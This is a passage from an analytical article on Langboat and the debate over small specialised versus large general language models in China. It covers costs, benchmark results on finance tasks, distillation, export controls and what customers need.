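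Langboat's product page still listed models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters for customers in particular fields, alongside the 100-billion-parameter model. The company seems to have added large models and kept the small ones for jobs that suited them.

### Customers and the move to agents

Translation was one of those jobs. Langboat claims that its machine translation made translators at the investment bank CICC 40 per cent more efficient, and quotes the bank's head of translation as saying the result "far exceeded expectations". The figure could mean that they translated 40 per cent more text per hour, which would cut the time per document by about 29 per cent, or that each document took 40 per cent less time, which would raise hourly output by 67 per cent.

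The claim is the best customer result Langboat has published in support of Zhou's original idea, although Langboat is describing its own product. The company says its translation products make wide use of models based on BERT and T5, the two designs behind its early Mengzi models, so CICC's translators may well have used an older, specialised model. But an improvement over the bank's previous way of working does not show that a large general model would have done worse. Langboat's other financial customers include the market-data company RoyalFlush and the fund manager Huaxia Fund, but it has given no comparable figures for them.

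By the spring of 2026 Langboat was presenting itself mainly as a supplier of office software. Its products included a knowledge base that answers employees' questions, a meeting assistant and a tool for building agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. The meeting assistant, which Langboat says runs on Mengzi GPT, transcribes speech and analyses what people said.

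The newest product was LangClaw, which the company calls a platform for "digital workers". According to Langboat's *LangClaw Enterprise Digital Workforce Platform*, large models interpret a request, break it into steps and carry them out across a customer's systems, with several agents working together. This is very different from training one model for one task. It also makes the choice of model less visible to customers, who pay for finished work and may never learn the size of the models behind it.

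Langboat also changed how it describes its past. It now calls itself one of China's earliest start-ups focused on large language models, and its undated founder profile, *Dr. Ming Zhou*, calls UniLM, his group's 2019 model, a large language model. The profile still mentions lightweight pre-trained models, but only as one of the company's technologies, along with machine translation and text generation.

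## The case for scale and the evidence on each point of dispute

Jiang Daxin, like Zhou, is a Microsoft veteran who started a language-model company in China, but he favors large models. He founded StepFun in Shanghai in April 2023 to build general models. In July 2024 he predicted that language models would eventually have hundreds of trillions of parameters, according to The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder* (2024). Even 100 trillion parameters would be about a million times as many as the first Mengzi model had.

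Jiang said that the successive upgrades of OpenAI's GPT models and the supercomputing centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were paying for "all validate the effectiveness of scaling laws". The spending is weaker evidence than the models, since all three companies could have misjudged the returns. Jiang himself said that the supply of data and staff, and worries about returns, might affect the pace.

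### Why one large model might replace many small ones

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI in Beijing, made a fuller case for scale in a February 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk published in English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Yang was the first author of the paper on XLNet, one of the models in Zhou and Zhang's table of training costs, and he had worked on Pangu and Wu Dao. He said that in 70 to 80 years of AI research, "the only thing that actually works is the scaling law".

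He cited BERT, the design behind the first Mengzi models, as a dead end, saying that "no matter how much you scaled it, it could never write an article". This objection applies to the design more than to small size. But a model that can write can also be given tasks through a prompt, and results from GPT-3 had shown that this ability improves with size.

Yang therefore expected fine-tuning to disappear eventually. A brokerage could then change its news categories by editing the prompt. Yang thought such prompts could grow from 10 words to a million.

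A model this flexible also threatens companies whose products perform a single function. The journalist Ben Jiang reported in *Amid China's AI investment fever* that the investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu had called ChatGPT a possible curse for AI start-ups because it could outperform many of their existing functions.

The price of large models has fallen a long way, which weakens the obvious objection to using them for everything. Winston Ma reports in *Why developing countries should look to China to leapfrog into LLM markets* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered its main model in May 2024 at 1 yuan for 2 million Chinese characters. That is about 11 US cents per million tokens, at a time when OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-4o. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that in July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50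 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Does a small specialist beat a general model in its field?

In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, presented BloombergGPT, a large finance-specific model with 50 billion parameters. Its training collection held 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, wrote that general models could not replace domain-specific ones, and reported that theirs beat existing models on financial tasks by a wide margin. *FinGPT* (2023) put the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million, or roughly 19 million yuan, somewhat less than Zhou was advising start-ups to spend that March.

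BloombergGPT's lead did not last. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's general models on eight sets of financial tasks, with at most 20 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. They compared the results with BloombergGPT's published scores and with those of the best models other researchers had fine-tuned for each task.

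| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4, best result | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | – | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Recognising names in contracts | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Extracting relations from company filings | – | 46.9 | 56.3 |
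| Calculations from financial reports | – | 78.0 | 68.9 |
| The same in a conversation | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4, a general model, beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both have scores, even though BloombergGPT's training data included 363 billion tokens of financial text. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason, although it was also a newer model with different training.

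The fine-tuned models did much better. They clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines, names and relations, and nearly matched it on the three sentiment tasks. The best model on headlines was a BERT model with the same basic design as the first Mengzi. It beat GPT-4 by more than nine points on a task very similar to the brokerage's. GPT-4 had a large advantage only on tasks that required reasoning with numbers.

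Zhou's 2021 recipe combined training on a field's text with fine-tuning for a task, and these results support the fine-tuning much more than the training on a field's text. Langboat's own finance model had shown the same pattern, since the extra financial text barely improved its scores.

Fine-tuned models can also be fragile. The model that scored highest on names was a simple statistical one trained on similar contracts. When it was trained on general text instead, its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2, below GPT-4's score with no examples. A company whose documents change often might reasonably prefer a general model like GPT-4. GPT-4 is also old now, and current models would probably do better on most of these tasks.

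By 2025 much of the argument had moved from single tasks to agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at Nvidia, argues that an agent spends most of its time on narrow, repetitive steps, such as filling in a form in a fixed format, and that a small model is good enough for them. The paper counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device, which then included most models below 10 billion parameters, ten times the upper limit of Zhou's lightweight range.

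The paper collects results from developers and contains no new tests. In one result, an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Many of the other comparisons are with large models of the same period, so the small models' gains don't come only from being newer. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and writing code while running about 15 times as fast.

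The main objection, which the paper discusses at length, is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. The reply is that a company can fine-tune the small model until it is reliable enough, let it compute for longer before it answers, and break difficult work into easy steps. This meets the objection for customers who only need work of a certain standard, but it does not show that the small model is better, because a company could fine-tune the large model too. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a survey published in October 2025, recommends small models as the default and large ones for cases such as long chains of reasoning and safety-critical judgement.

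Yang had already accepted part of this. In a 2024 discussion of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, he said companies with fewer resources could still reach peak performance in specialised domains through further training. However, when companies divide work by difficulty, the easier work doesn't always go to a small model. Gordon reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives its "lower-level work" in coding to Kimi, which comes from a family of very large models.

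### Is small cheaper once everything is counted?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model has 10 to 30 times less delay, and uses 10 to 30 times less energy and computing, than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Most of that difference follows directly from size, since 175 billion is 25 times 7 billion.

Mixture-of-experts models have weakened this link between size and cost because they leave most of their parameters unused for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues' *面向数智商务的大模型垂域化关键技术研究* ("Key technologies for domain-specific large models in digital business", 2025). It therefore needs about 5 times as much computing per token as a 7-billion-parameter model, although it is 96 times as large. Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the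 Step Series* reports that StepFun used the same design for Step-2, its trillion-parameter model.

The idle parameters still take up memory, because the model may need any of them for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fills 1,342 gigabytes, or at least 56 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. A cloud company can spread the cost of that hardware over thousands of customers. A bank with a few hundred users would leave most of the hardware idle for much of the day, so a small model still has an advantage there.

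For a customer who can use the cloud, staff may cost more than computing. Suppose the brokerage sorts 10,000 stories a day and sends the model 2,000 characters for each, half of them instructions. At ByteDance's 2024 price, those 20 million characters cost 10 yuan a day, or 3,650 yuan a year. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put the average pay of a Chinese AI engineer at about 402,000 yuan a year. One week of that pay would cover two years of sorting. At this volume, a small model could save money only if it needed almost no staff time.

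*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* concedes much of this. Calculations of running costs often leave out staff and setup, and a specialised model is harder to keep in use than a general one. The paper says "the jury is still out" on whether large providers' economies of scale outweigh the savings from small models.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one, can reduce the cost of building the specialist. The paper describes how a company might do this. The company starts with a large model and records the requests and answers, removing confidential data. Software groups the requests into recurring tasks, and engineers fine-tune a small model for each group, usually on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The result is close to Zhou's original plan of one model per task, except that the large model labels the examples.

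The teacher's answers are cheap. For 100,000 answers of 200 tokens each, the output costs about $17 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $1,000 from Fable. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues considered distillation impractical for ordinary use because someone had to train the teacher first. The teacher still needs training, but the company that wants the small model no longer has to do it.

Small models distilled from large ones depend on other companies continuing to build large models and on having access to them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own "DeepSeek moment"* that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through distillation. Beijing calls such claims groundless. A Chinese company that distils from an open Chinese model avoids this dispute, but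 the quality of its small model still depends on the race to build large models, which Zhou advised start-ups to stay out of.

### Can Chinese companies afford the race?

Some Chinese companies can build very large models. On 30 June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported Meituan's claim that it was China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware. DeepSeek had used Chinese chips to run its similarly sized V4-Pro but not to train it, which is far more demanding. Two weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Gordon describes as the largest open-source model ever. Moonshot's own tests consistently placed it among the top three models in the world.

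Moonshot is the best counterexample to Zhou's 2023 advice because it was a three-year-old start-up, whereas Meituan is a large company, though Moonshot's investors did include Alibaba and Tencent. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, took a course closer to the one Zhou recommended. It began in 2023 as a developer of large models and soon turned to agents for tasks such as procurement and insurance broking, according to Ngai and Leung.

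A company that can build such a model may still not make money from it. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had revenue of $106 million in 2025, and at times in 2026 investors valued it at more than $127 billion, about 1,200 times that revenue. Its shares then fell 40 per cent in two days after Kimi K3 came out. Companies like this can afford to compete while investors are willing to fund them.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai responded to scarce computing by each concentrating on one efficient flagship model. Alibaba, which has far more computing, could maintain whole families of models in different sizes. Zhou had treated the shortage as a reason to build small models, but the three laboratories built large ones that leave most of their parameters idle at any one time.

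American export controls are the main cause of the shortage. The United States began cutting China off from the best processors in 2022, and Gordon reports that Chinese laboratories have had to get more performance out of weaker hardware. But local chips are cheaper, and George Chen, a partner at the consultancy the Asia Group, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten for the price of one Nvidia chip.

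LongCat-2.0 suggests that the controls will not stop Chinese companies from training very large models, though training may be slower or more expensive than with Nvidia's chips. Meituan needed clusters of tens of thousands of processors, which few start-ups could buy.

In the 2024 discussion that Geopolitechs transcribed, Yang said that scaling would continue, but that many recent improvements had come from better algorithms and data for post-training.

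This helps Zhou's argument, because if methods matter more than the size of the training run, a laboratory with fewer chips can stay competitive, and many of the same methods also improve small models. But in the interview that ChinaTalk translated, Yang also called computing power "a necessary condition". Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a shortage of chips may keep a laboratory from finding future improvements as well as from training its next large model. Yang expected Moonshot to train a model with 10²⁶ operations within a year, more than 300 times what GPT-3 needed.

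### What do Chinese customers need?

Many customers in finance and medicine need to keep their data on their own machines. In 2024 Beijing held a competition in which public bodies and companies set 15 tasks for developers of large models. According to *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告* ("Industry applications of large AI models in Beijing"; Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, 2024), the two financial institutions that set tasks and one of the two hospitals allowed only on-premises deployment. For the other 12 tasks, developers could take the data away, in many cases after the owners had removed identifying details.

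On-premises deployment doesn't rule out a large model. A bank can download DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models and run them itself, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that users of such open models keep control of their data. But the bank needs the hardware, and the Beijing commission found that buyers differed mainly in their technical ability:

- Organisations with strong IT departments tended to buy a general model, adapt it themselves and run it in their own computing centres.
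- Those with less expertise bought a machine with the model already installed.
- The weakest preferred finished applications in the public cloud.

Small models have the clearest advantage in the middle group, which has confidential data but no computing centre. The commission warned that hospitals in particular faced very high costs to buy and maintain their own hardware.

The competition also showed that private data can help without a private model. In finance, developers got noticeably more accurate answers by letting the model search the customer's documents first. Such a system can use a new regulation as soon as someone adds it to the collection. BloombergGPT's training text, by contrast, ended in July 2022, and *FinGPT* points out that keeping a model like that up to date means paying for more training.

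Ma, who teaches at New York University and has no evident connection with Langboat, reached a conclusion similar to Zhou's in 2024. He argued that Chinese start-ups could not match the technology giants' money or computing power and should work where they had unusual data. He wrote that small models could be faster, cheaper and more accurate for specific tasks, and that companies often ran them on their own premises. But the models he calls small have tens of billions of parameters, at least ten times Zhou's 2021 limit, and he gives no test results. His main example, the advertising-video company FancyTech, owed its success to carefully labelled data, and he does not say how large its model was.

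Low spending on software is another reason for Chinese customers to look for something cheap. Ngai and Leung write that Chinese companies are reluctant to pay for services and often build their own tools, which leaves China with a software market about a quarter the size of America's. Lower salaries also reduce what a company saves by automating office work. However, the Beijing commission reports that some carmakers planned to spend from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan on developing large-model applications.

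A customer on a small budget may well choose a small model, but it need not buy one from a company like Langboat. Free open models come in many sizes, and a business that already writes its own software can adapt one itself. Suppliers like Langboat also face competition from cheap general models. Zhou could therefore be right about what many Chinese companies need and still struggle to sell it to them.
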